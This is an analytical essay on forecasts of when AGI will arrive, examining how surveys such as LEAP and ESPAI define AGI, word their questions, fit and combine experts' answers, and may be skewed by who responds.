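LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so AGI doesn't arrive until AI can do the hardest one. Alexander's definition requires only 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If AI could do 90% of those jobs in 2034 and the rest took until 2050, AGI would arrive in 2034 by his definition and 2050 by LEAP's. Those are the median dates that he and LEAP's experts give, so their forecasts could differ by sixteen years even if they agree completely about how AI will develop.

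LEAP is more lenient than ESPAI on cost. A system that did everything at three times the price of human labour would pass LEAP's test, which allows up to five times, but would fail the test for HLMI, which must be cheaper than people. LEAP also requires commercial availability, so a system a company kept for its own use would not qualify.

Even the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, has described its threshold for AGI in two ways. The main text of its report on the 2026 answers sets the threshold at a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote is stricter about performance, since the best human is harder to beat than the 90th percentile, but it is looser about breadth, since it doesn't require 90% of the tasks in every occupation. It also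 doesn't mention cost.

Metaculus has separate questions for the first "weakly general" AI and the "first general" AI, and only the second requires robotic skills. A program that could do every desk job might satisfy LEAP's definition and still fail Metaculus's harder one because it couldn't control a robot. Forecasts of remote work also leave out physical work. Ege Erdil's median of 2045 is for the full automation of remote work, a stricter standard than in his 2023 forecast, which was for 99% of remote jobs.

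Forecasts of automated AI research cover much less than forecasts of AGI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI will be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. According to the paper, this work may be automated before most other jobs because it is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have a strong motive to automate it and unmatched data on how their own staff work. So a forecaster can consistently expect automated AI research in 2028 and AGI, by LEAP's definition, in 2045, unless she also thinks that automated research would quickly produce everything else the definition requires.

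Most people think AI is much closer to a single impressive feat than to doing an ordinary job. In *The AI expectations gap*, a note published by Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and just over half. People may overrate how hard their own job is to automate, and "adults" and "workers" are not quite the same group. Still, the gap is very large, both among the public and among people who build AI.

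The small Cybernews poll of October 2026 used a loose definition of AGI, and 22% of researchers said it already existed. Playtech reports that only 6% said the same of superintelligence, which would have to be considerably better than the best human experts.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

LEAP's dates for AGI apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts' 25% chance of AGI by 2039 falls to 20% (25% × 80%).

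An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so the unconditional median falls in about 2057 or 2058. Reports that omit the condition and give 2050 as the experts' date put it seven or eight years too early.

These figures are only approximate, because the expert with the middle answer to one question need not have the middle answer to the other. Suppose a panel has just three experts:

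| | Chance that AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance by 2039, if it does | Overall chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Expert 2 | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Expert 3 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

The median answers are 80% and 25%, as in LEAP, and multiplying them gives 20%. But the median of the experts' overall chances is 12.5%. If Expert 1 and Expert 3 swapped their answers in the middle column, the median overall chance would be about 24%. The Forecasting Research Institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

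Other forecasts depend on conditions with no stated probability. ESPAI's HLMI date is conditional on no major disruption to science, while Sentinel and Daniel Kokotajlo's group leave out deliberate slowdowns. To get an unconditional forecast, the reader has to estimate how likely the condition is to hold. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2031 provided nobody slows AI down, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay AGI past 2031, her overall chance by 2031 is 35%. A critic who believes a slowdown is likely could accept her view of the technology and still expect a much later date.

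The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that measured how adding a condition changed forecasts. Superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. When they assumed that AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the figure rose to 18%. Quoting the 18% without that condition would therefore more than double their forecast.

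The two figures also imply that the superforecasters could consistently give the condition at most about a 44% chance. If they gave it 60%, the cases where it holds would alone contribute 0.6 × 18%, or about 11%, which is more than their overall 8%. This again treats group medians as if they belonged to one person.

### The dispute over LEAP's 23%

LEAP's figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030 comes from a question in the panel's first wave. The question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and its announcement post originally presented the experts' average answer as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

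But LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made by then. The answer is an expected share of votes, not the probability of the scenario. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, for example, may be almost certain that she will win.

A forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the problem, and titotal set out the mathematics in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She also expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it if it isn't. LEAP scores answers by squared error, which rewards people for giving the probability-weighted average of the possible results. Her best answer is about 35%, even though she thinks the chance of rapid progress is 23%. If LEAP scored by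 absolute error instead, her best answer would be the more likely result, 20%.

We can also use the same assumptions to work back from an expert's answer to what she believes. If she expects 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" even when progress is slower, an answer of 23% implies that she gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If she expects a cautious panel, with 60% choosing "rapid" when it is true and nobody choosing it otherwise, the same answer implies a 38% chance. We can't tell from the published average which is closer to what the experts believed.

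We also don't know how many panellists answered the question as written. It ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. titotal thinks many people gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said he did. If everyone did, the original description of the 23% would be nearly right.

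The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism of its wording and corrected the white paper. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, it also changed the announcement. In the corrected text, the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

The institute defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so nobody could objectively score a direct forecast of it, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that the format separates panellists' own views from what they expect their peers to conclude, so someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast everyone else's votes.

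titotal agreed that surveys need some questions with answers that can be scored, but doubted that one number could separate the two things. One person may answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it. Another may answer 50% because he thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and then asking separately how the panel would vote. This seems clearly better, since LEAP could still score the second answer.

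Karger also objected that the error had little effect on the white paper's five main findings, each of which had other support. That is fair for the white paper as a whole, but only a few of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and this one was the closest to a question about transformative AI by 2030. The 23% is therefore poor evidence either way about whether experts give early arrival a substantial chance.

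LEAP's AGI question is less confusing because experts answer it with a probability, but that probability still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel. An expert who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive before 2100, and 90% sure that most of the panel would recognise it, should answer about 81%, or slightly more if she thinks the panel might announce AGI too soon.

Bouchard also objected to the slow scenario. It was the least progress panellists could choose, yet it included AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard guessed that the chance of all this by the end of 2030 was well below one in a thousand, and noted that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. If the lowest option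 is already ambitious, the faster scenarios may seem more normal to panellists than they otherwise would.

One of the white paper's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose "slow". The instructions also said that some abilities might advance faster than others. Some panellists had complained of the opposite, that AI could already do everything in the slow scenario. The author added that a short list of scenarios could never cover every possibility, and that LEAP had other questions for the extremes.

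The reply addresses the complaint that some people had no suitable option, but the descriptions may still have influenced the answers. LEAP could test this by giving a random half of the panel a less ambitious slow scenario. Bouchard's estimate now looks far too low, at least for software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in May 2026 that an Anthropic model could complete software tasks that take human experts about three hours, with 80% success. LEAP's median expert expects the same success rate on eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the slow scenario requires AI to complete only about half of such jobs. The robots are harder to judge, but those in the scenario can be slow, need occasional help and work in only some homes, which is a much weaker requirement than Metaculus's "reliable and general" robot.

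## What happens to the early tail when many forecasts are combined into one?

Even if every expert answered the same well-worded question, someone would still have to combine hundreds of answers into one forecast. The method they choose can preserve the probability that a minority gives to early dates or reduce it to zero. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, some of the researchers estimated the chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) within ten years. The mean of their answers was 6%, and the median was zero.

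### From three answers to a curve

Half of ESPAI's respondents named years and half gave probabilities. To combine the two groups, the organisers needed a complete curve for each person, but each had given only three points. As *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes, they first removed unusable answers, such as probabilities that fell as the dates got later. They then fitted a Gamma distribution to each remaining set of three points.

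The Gamma distribution is a standard family of curves for waiting times, each determined by two numbers, a scale and a shape. Changing the scale stretches or shrinks every date by the same factor, so only the shape affects the ratios between dates. Three answers give two ratios, the 50% date divided by the 10% date and the 90% date divided by the 50% date, and one shape usually can't match both.

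This hardly matters for a typical respondent. The median answers for HLMI, the all-tasks milestone, were 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. A Gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 52 years, close to the median answer of 50.

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of AGI within 3 years, 50% within 50 years and 90% within 100 years, perhaps because she thinks there is a small chance that current methods will get there very soon. A Gamma curve fitted to her last two answers gives only about a 0.1% chance within 3 years, instead of 10%. One fitted to her first two answers gives about a 68% chance within 100 years, instead of 90%.

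The organisers chose between such curves by minimising squared error, the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. The first curve misses by 10 percentage points and the second by 22, so the second has almost five times the squared error. The fitted curve is therefore close to the first, and her early tail disappears.

Throughout the 2023 data, Adamczewski found that when the Gamma curve fitted badly, it tended to match two points well and miss the third, and the worst miss was always at the 10% or 90% answer. This happens because lowering a 10% answer to zero, or raising a 90% answer to 100%, adds only 0.01 to the squared error, while a mistake about the 50% answer can add up to 0.25. In one example, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

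He recommends log loss instead. This penalty grows without limit as the fitted probability approaches 0% or 100% if the respondent's own answer does not. By that measure, the second of the two curves above fits better.

Curve fitting similarly distorted the answers of people who doubted that the milestone would ever arrive. The organisers recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years and found that the exact number didn't affect the results. Suppose someone answers 10 years for a 10% chance, 30 years for a 50% chance and "never" for a 90% chance. The squared-error fit passes through the first two points and reaches 90% after about 70 years, so the curve no longer reflects that person's doubt.

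The combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski corrected for these problems by refitting the data with log loss, other standard distributions, or flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. He suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, with a little over 15% extremely poor, but he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

When a fitted curve lowers one respondent's 10% answer to zero, that person's forecast drops by ten percentage points at that date. If a sixth of respondents lost that much in the same year, the average would fall by less than two points. In practice the losses fall in different years, so the average drops by even less in any one year.

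### Three ways to combine the curves

The next step, combining the forecasts, matters much more. Suppose three experts give AGI a 2%, 5% and 60% chance of arriving by 2030. What is the group's forecast?

The mean of probabilities adds the three and divides by three, which gives about 22%. The median is the middle answer, 5%.

The geometric mean of odds takes longer to calculate. The first step is to convert each probability into odds by dividing the chance that AGI arrives by the chance that it doesn't, which gives 0.0204, 0.0526 and 1.5. The second is to multiply these odds together and take the cube root (the nth root for n experts), which gives 0.117. The last is to convert that back into a probability by dividing it by one plus itself, which gives about 10.5%.

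Changing one expert's answer at a time shows how the methods differ.

| Three experts' answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 60% | 22% | 5% | 10.5% |
| 2%, 5%, 6% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.02%, 5%, 60% | 22% | 5% | 2.4% |
| 0%, 5%, 60% | 22% | 5% | 0% |

Taking the mean of the experts' probabilities amounts to picking an expert at random and believing that person's forecast. One expert who expects AGI soon can add a lot of probability to the early years, but an expert who is sure it won't come soon can't subtract much, because lowering a forecast from 2% to 0.02% barely changes its average with a forecast of 60%.

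The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest are. This protects the result against someone who misread the question or is wildly overconfident, but it also means that a median of 5% stays at 5% whether the most worried expert says 6% or 60%. When fewer than half of a group give early arrival a substantial chance, the group's median will not show how high that minority's estimates are.

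The geometric mean of odds treats extreme answers as strong evidence. This makes sense if someone who says 0.02% has good reasons for not saying 2%, but much less sense if people type very small numbers carelessly. A single answer of exactly zero makes the whole group's combined forecast zero.

For this reason, Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean of odds on ESPAI. In almost any year, many of the fitted curves gave probabilities indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. He did try a version that raises probabilities below a lower limit to that limit and reduces those above an upper limit to that one. With limits of about 10% and 90%, the result roughly matched the ordinary mean. Similarly, in the example above, changing the 2% and 5% to 10% raises the geometric mean of odds to 21%, close to the ordinary mean of 22%.

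So using the mean on this survey is roughly like refusing to believe anyone who gives a probability below 10% or above 90%. He considers that an extreme level of distrust, especially because the survey asked half the respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

Atkinson didn't have this problem with the individual forecasts behind another AGI estimate, which he was adding to Epoch AI's review of timelines. He fitted Gamma curves to the forecasts, combined them by the geometric mean of odds and got a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100. These figures were close to an existing combination of the same forecasts, and slightly higher for the early years. The geometric mean of odds therefore doesn't always produce a thin early tail. Whether it does depends on how many people give probabilities near zero, as many did in ESPAI.

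### What the choice does to real answers

For each year, ESPAI's organisers took the mean of the probabilities on 1,714 people's fitted curves to produce the published HLMI forecast. That mean reaches 50% in 2047. 80,000 Hours calls this date "the median estimate", which is true of the combined curve, but readers could easily take it to mean the date given by the researcher in the middle.

Half the respondents gave probabilities directly, and Adamczewski lists both the mean and the median of their answers, so we can compare the two without any curve-fitting.

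| Milestone | Within | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (all tasks) | 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| HLMI (all tasks) | 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| HLMI (all tasks) | 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| FAOL (all occupations) | 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| FAOL (all occupations) | 20 years | 12% | 2% |
| FAOL (all occupations) | 50 years | 25% | 10% |

For HLMI, the mean and median are fairly similar at 40 years, but at ten years the mean is almost twice the median. This is because a probability can't be below zero, so if most people say something between 0% and 10%, the only answers far from the rest are high ones, and those raise the mean. The reverse happens for FAOL by 2200, when most respondents' curves are high and a minority of sceptics pull the mean below the median.

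The median curve therefore has thinner tails than the mean curve. It starts lower, climbs faster and finishes higher for every milestone Adamczewski plotted. Someone who saw only the median curve would think researchers as a group were more confident about the date than they are.

Whether the mean's larger early tail is an advantage depends on who is responsible for it. At least 15% of those respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance or more within ten years, and their answers contribute at least 7.5 of the mean's 18 percentage points. The averages don't show whether these people follow AI progress closely or answered carelessly. Leaving their views out would be a mistake in the first case, while the median would be closer to what the survey should report in the second.

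Readers can also misjudge the spread of opinion from the published charts, which show a narrow band around the average curve. The band is a 95% confidence interval for the mean, so it shows how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers, not how much the researchers disagree. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. He would rather shade the middle half of the curves.

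### Why one reanalysis is so much later

Adamczewski's own summary of the 2023 survey looks like a major correction. The published HLMI curve reached 20% in 2031, and his reaches 20% in 2048. But he changed two important things at once. He used the median instead of the mean, and he merged the answers about HLMI with the much later answers about FAOL, giving each question equal weight. (He also used the flexible curves, which made little difference.)

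The published figures allow a rough estimate of what merging alone would have done. For 2037, the published FAOL curve gives 10% and the HLMI curve a little over 30%, so their average is just above 20%. The third row of the table shows the same calculation for the other dates.

| Curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean (his rerun of the original method) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
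| Both merged, mean (estimated) | about 2036 | in the 2070s | well after 2110 |
| Both merged, median (his preferred version) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 20% date moves 17 years later, about five from merging the questions and about twelve from switching from the mean to the median. So most of the delay in the early part of the forecast comes from how he combined individual forecasts.

At the 50% point, by contrast, merging the questions accounts for nearly all of the shift from 2047 to 2073. He notes that when he keeps the questions separate, his method gives median years very similar to those from the original method.

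Most strangely, his curve reaches 80% seven years before the published HLMI curve, even though he added many later forecasts. Merging moved the 80% date much later, but taking the median then moved it earlier, because a minority of people with extremely late dates no longer affected it.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, and says the mean is also reasonable. He chose the median because it conveniently gives the same curve whether we take the median probability in each year or the median year for each probability. He suspected that this was a theorem but hadn't proved it. The basic argument is that if at least half the respondents give a probability of at least 20% by 2048, then the median probability in 2048 is at least 20%, and the median year for 20% is 2048 or earlier. Each of these statements about the medians implies the other, except in some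 cases with an even number of respondents or flat curves.

The mean doesn't have this property, because a few people who answer in millions of years make the mean of the years useless.

It would therefore be wrong to cite 2048 as the date the survey should have given for a 20% chance. He has a better case for merging the two questions (he rates his confidence in that as moderate), but merging them explains less than a third of the change.

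### What "the median expert" hides

LEAP usually summarizes forecasts differently, asking each expert for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile and then reporting the panel's median for each. When *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gives a 25% chance of something, it is referring to the median of the experts' 25th percentiles.

Suppose a panel has 100 experts, who all give AGI an 8% chance by 2030 and put their 25th percentile at 2039. Now suppose that 25 of them raise their chance by 2030 to 60%, which moves their own 25th percentiles to 2030 or earlier. The median 25th percentile is still 2039, and the other two published medians also stay the same, because the other 75 experts haven't changed their forecasts. The panel's mean chance of AGI by 2030 has risen from 8% to 21%, but a reader who had only the three medians couldn't detect the change.

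For several questions, the LEAP paper publishes a pooled distribution alongside the medians. It shows what these medians leave out by combining each expert's uncertainty with the disagreement between experts. To produce it, the researchers fit a curve to each expert's three percentiles, using a Gamma distribution for quantities with one limit and a Beta distribution for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit. They then average the fitted distributions, with weights that correct for the make-up of the panel.

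| Question | Median 25th and 75th percentiles | Pooled 25th and 75th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours that generative AI assists, 2030 | 9% and 28% | 7% and 35% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, 2030 | 8% and 35% | 7% and 46% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs, 2040 | 10% and 43% | 8% and 54% |

The pooled ranges are about 40% to 45% wider, and most of the extra width is on the side of faster progress. According to the paper, the range between the median percentiles isn't a typical confidence interval.

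For AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the spring 2026 answers gives only the panel's medians, including a median of 2039 for the conditional 25th percentile. A pooled 25th percentile would probably be somewhat earlier. On the three questions in the table, pooling lowered the bottom figure by between 14% and 19%. If it shortened the 13-year wait until 2039 by as much, the date would be about 2037. This comparison is crude, since dates for AGI may not be spread like shares of taxi rides, but it suggests that pooling wouldn't greatly change the panel's forecast for the late 2030s.

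The chance of AGI by 2030 is harder to estimate, and pooling wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Most experts' 25th percentiles are well after 2030, so the probability they give to the next few years would have to come from a part of the fitted curve where they gave no answers. LEAP's researchers warn that their pooled results may be less reliable in the tails for this reason. ESPAI asked half its respondents for the date by which they put the probability at 10%. LEAP could ask for that date too, or for the probability by 2030.

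A pooled distribution also isn't automatically the best forecast. The LEAP paper cites a result by the statisticians Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging several well-calibrated forecasts produces one that is not well calibrated. The pooled curve describes what the panel believes, but that alone doesn't establish whether anyone should adopt it as their own view.

LEAP uses the mean for its three scenarios of AI progress by 2030, because the answers have to add up to 100% and medians might not. The much-quoted 23% for rapid progress is a mean, and the median was 20%. High answers from a minority therefore raised the figure by only about three points, too little to explain why it seems so high next to the panel's AGI dates.

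### An omitted tail and an unreported one

If the organisers publish only medians, readers can't recover a minority's high probability of early arrival without the individual answers. But if they publish an averaged curve, it includes the early tail, so readers can look it up even when a journalist quotes only the midpoint.

ESPAI's 2023 forecast for HLMI is a case of the second kind. The published curve gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2031, and the summary at the top of the paper gives both 2027 and the better-known 2047. Only accounts that quoted 2047 alone left out the early tail. Adamczewski advises against reducing the survey to one year and suggests quoting the 20% and 80% dates instead. However, his shortest recommended wording, that full automation is "most likely" to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, also leaves out the 20% chance that it becomes feasible before 2048.

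The early tail was much smaller for FAOL than for the other question. The same researchers' averaged FAOL curve did not reach 10% until 2037, so even a report that quoted the whole curve would have shown little chance of full automation within five years.

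## Do surveys and official reports leave out early arrival?

No method of combining forecasts can include people who never gave one. ESPAI's organisers find respondents through academic papers, so they may miss some of the researchers building the most advanced AI, who no longer publish many. But people who volunteer to forecast AGI often expect it soon. The choice of respondents could therefore make a published date too late or too early.

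### Who answered the largest survey

For the December 2024 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in a leading journal. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 people replied, about 10%. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

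That means it dropped 472 replies, almost a quarter of the total. This didn't necessarily bias the results. If a similar share of all the invitations went to the wrong people, about 10% of the right people still replied.

The organisers think the survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier AI companies, because these companies have published less and less at the six venues in recent years. They also caution that the sample doesn't represent all AI experts or the AI industry.

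The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered. Anyone whose first paper at these venues appeared in 2024 could not take part. A reader who sees the survey's 2042 date for HLMI in a news story this autumn may think it is a current forecast. We can't tell whether the date would now be earlier or later, because several well-known forecasters moved theirs later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

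Forecasts about AI can go out of date in weeks. On 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its LEAP panel how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that could already complete tasks of about three hours.

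### What the tests of non-response can rule out

The 2023 round had a response rate of 15%. Katja Grace, the survey's lead organiser, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that this is normal or even high for such a large survey. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another large survey of AI researchers, with similar recruitment methods, had a response rate of 4%.

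A sample with a normal response rate can still be unrepresentative, so the organisers also looked up demographic details for many of the people who hadn't replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates, but women replied at about 66% of the overall rate and people with first degrees from Asian universities at about 84%.

The second difference matters more for AGI dates. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. If more of them had replied, the published date would have been earlier, though probably not by much. Even if they made up half of the people invited and expected HLMI thirty years earlier on average than everyone else, correcting for the missing replies would make the average date only about two and a half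 years earlier.

Critics have mostly worried about the opposite bias, that people alarmed about AI were more willing to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported this kind of criticism of the 2023 survey. Grace agrees that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to reply, and a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But she argues that there were too few such researchers to affect the results much, since only 10.3% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

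She also found that respondents who had thought only a little or very little about those impacts gave the same median estimate as the whole sample, a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a similar disaster. This is good evidence that committed safety researchers didn't produce the 5% figure. It is weaker evidence about AGI dates, because people can agree on the risk from advanced AI and still disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

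The invitation has a similar limitation. It described the topic as "the future of AI progress", which might interest someone who thinks AI is about to transform the world more than someone who expects little to change. The organisers left out any mention of risk so that worried researchers would have no special reason to accept. They also offered payment and sent many reminders, which should have brought in some of the less interested.

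People who quit partway through can't have changed the results much, because about 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most frequently skipped question, about how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher, still had a 90% response rate.

So any large bias would have to come from the 85% who never took part. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 18% on average. The table shows how much different assumptions would change that figure. The inputs in the first column are hypothetical, except for the 10% with a particular interest and the 85% who didn't respond.

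| Assumption | Mean chance of HLMI within ten years |
|---|---|
| Published answers | 18% |
| Remove the 10% with a particular interest in the subject, if they all said 50% | 14% |
| Raise frontier-company staff from 2% to 10% of the sample, if they average 60% | 21% |
| Add the 85% who didn't respond, if they average 10% | 11% |
| Add the 85% who didn't respond, if they average 30% | 28% |

Removing safety researchers or adding company staff changes the mean by only a few percentage points, even under quite extreme assumptions. A difference between respondents and non-respondents could matter much more. The demographic checks make a very large difference less likely but can't rule one out, because two researchers of the same sex with degrees from the same country may have very different views about AI.

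The choice of venues seems to have mattered little. In 2023 the organisers expanded the survey from two venues to six, and researchers from the four new venues had similar opinions to the rest. But all six venues are academic, so we can't infer from this what researchers who have stopped publishing think.

### Would more company researchers change the forecast?

In 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at frontier companies were less sceptical of explosive growth than academics were. But 20 of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so most of the sample took the possibility seriously.

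Other expert panels also include few company researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of which AI risks matter most, had 272 participants, of whom only nine worked at frontier AI companies. Besides published authors, the organisers' database included conference attendees and people whom other professionals had recommended. The organisers also took nominations from colleagues and professional networks, and people could nominate themselves through a public form.

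That study also shows why a higher response rate doesn't always mean a more representative panel. The organisers approached 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 (20%) took part, twice the response rate of the latest ESPAI survey. But the other 109 participants, 40% of the panel, came through the public form or professional networks, for which no response rate could be calculated.

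*Introducing LEAP* found no systematic differences in LEAP's first waves between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. If that is still true, replacing some of the panel's economists with industry professionals wouldn't change its forecasts much.

However, the industry group is broader than the staff of the few companies trying to build AGI, and the same announcement reports that the median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of those companies did. The leaders may expect AGI soon because they know about unreleased systems, in which case leaving them out loses information. They may also expect it because their money and reputations depend on fast progress, in which case leaving them out removes a bias.

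It is also unclear how much weight company researchers should have. A survey that counts every published author equally gives a small group little influence on the average, even if it includes everyone in that group. In the table, increasing company researchers' share of the sample fivefold raised the mean by only three points. Readers who think frontier researchers know far more than academics would learn more from seeing their forecasts separately, because adding a few hundred of them to the pool would barely change the average.

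### Selection towards early dates

Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone who thinks AI is heading for a dead end has less reason to make a career of it. This would affect ESPAI and LEAP as well as the companies. Even a perfect response rate wouldn't fix it, because the missing people never became AI researchers.

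The same thing probably happens when researchers choose an employer. People who expect AGI within a few years have an unusually strong reason to join a company building it or an organisation trying to make it safe. Anthropic's staff are much more bullish than the public, but they may have held this view before they joined, or formed it through the work, their colleagues or owning shares in the company. To separate these explanations, someone would need to survey people before they took the job and again afterwards.

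Volunteer forecasts show how early the dates can be in a self-selected group. The AI Futures Project invites anyone to forecast the coming year's AI progress. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the previous year's forecasters had a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. Researchers surveyed in ESPAI had recently given 2042 for HLMI. Some of that twelve-year gap must come from the definitions, since HLMI also covers physical tasks. The project mostly reaches people who already follow its work, so self-selection probably explains some of the gap too.

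People often say the same about Metaculus. In the discussion of the LEAP error that titotal analysed, Yarrow Bouchard called the site "aggressive and optimistic about AI capabilities" and said that many of its users come from the effective altruist and LessWrong communities, where belief in near-term AGI is strong. This is plausible, but Bouchard didn't measure it. The site's early dates don't prove it, because well-informed forecasters with no prior commitment might also give them.

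LEAP's superforecasters provide a partial check on self-selection, because people don't need an interest in AI to become superforecasters. If experts' dates were early only because believers in AGI had chosen to work on AI, we would expect superforecasters to give much later ones. In the first waves there were few differences between the groups, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. By spring 2026 the superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The superforecasters may have been persuaded by the experts' arguments, so the check isn't fully independent, but it counts against self-selection explaining most of the experts' forecasts.

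People who appear in the news are probably even less typical than people who answer surveys. The non-profit Palisade Research recently published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about the dangers of superintelligence. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade says the group isn't representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Only one of the twelve had worked at Anthropic.

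Those interviews are mainly about risk. Journalists probably also quote people who expect AGI early more often than people who expect it late, because "AGI in two years" is a better story than "AGI in forty". This is a guess, but someone could test it by taking a list of researchers with known forecasts and counting how often the press quotes each of them.

Of these effects, only the differences in response by sex and place of study have been measured directly, and the difference by place of study makes ESPAI's date slightly too late. There is good evidence that frontier companies are underrepresented, but the extent is uncertain. Self-selection into AI research, AI companies and forecasting sites is likely and would make dates earlier, but nobody yet knows by how many years.

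### How an official report can mention early arrival without forecasting it

Most ministers and officials will never read these surveys, but they may read a summary of the evidence such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which many governments back. The report forecasts that general-purpose AI will improve across many specialised fields by 2028 to 2030, and adds that experts disagree about how much it will improve and when. It also says that, if trends continue, AI could reach research-level performance across specialised scientific fields "in the next few years".

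So the report does include rapid progress. An AI that could do research-level work across the sciences would fall short of most definitions of AGI, but it would be much closer than anything governments have had to plan for until recently. However, the report's "could" doesn't specify how likely this is. Someone who thinks it has a 5% chance of happening by 2030 and someone who thinks it has a 60% chance could both agree with the sentence.

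According to the same source, early warning may also be poor because specific abilities can appear suddenly even while overall performance improves steadily. For example, AI models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Such jumps make planning difficult, because nobody can easily predict when AI will gain a strategically important ability. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are, and it isn't clear whether better prediction methods would help.

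This is a reason to keep some probability on early dates, but it doesn't support any particular number. Unexpected obstacles could also delay AGI, and a sudden improvement in arithmetic is much narrower than a sudden improvement in all abilities.

The report does give probabilities elsewhere, including the superforecasters' estimate of an 8% chance that AI progress would soon speed up about threefold. That estimate comes from a small pilot study and concerns the pace of progress, so it isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive. But it shows that an official report can include a named group's estimate without endorsing it.

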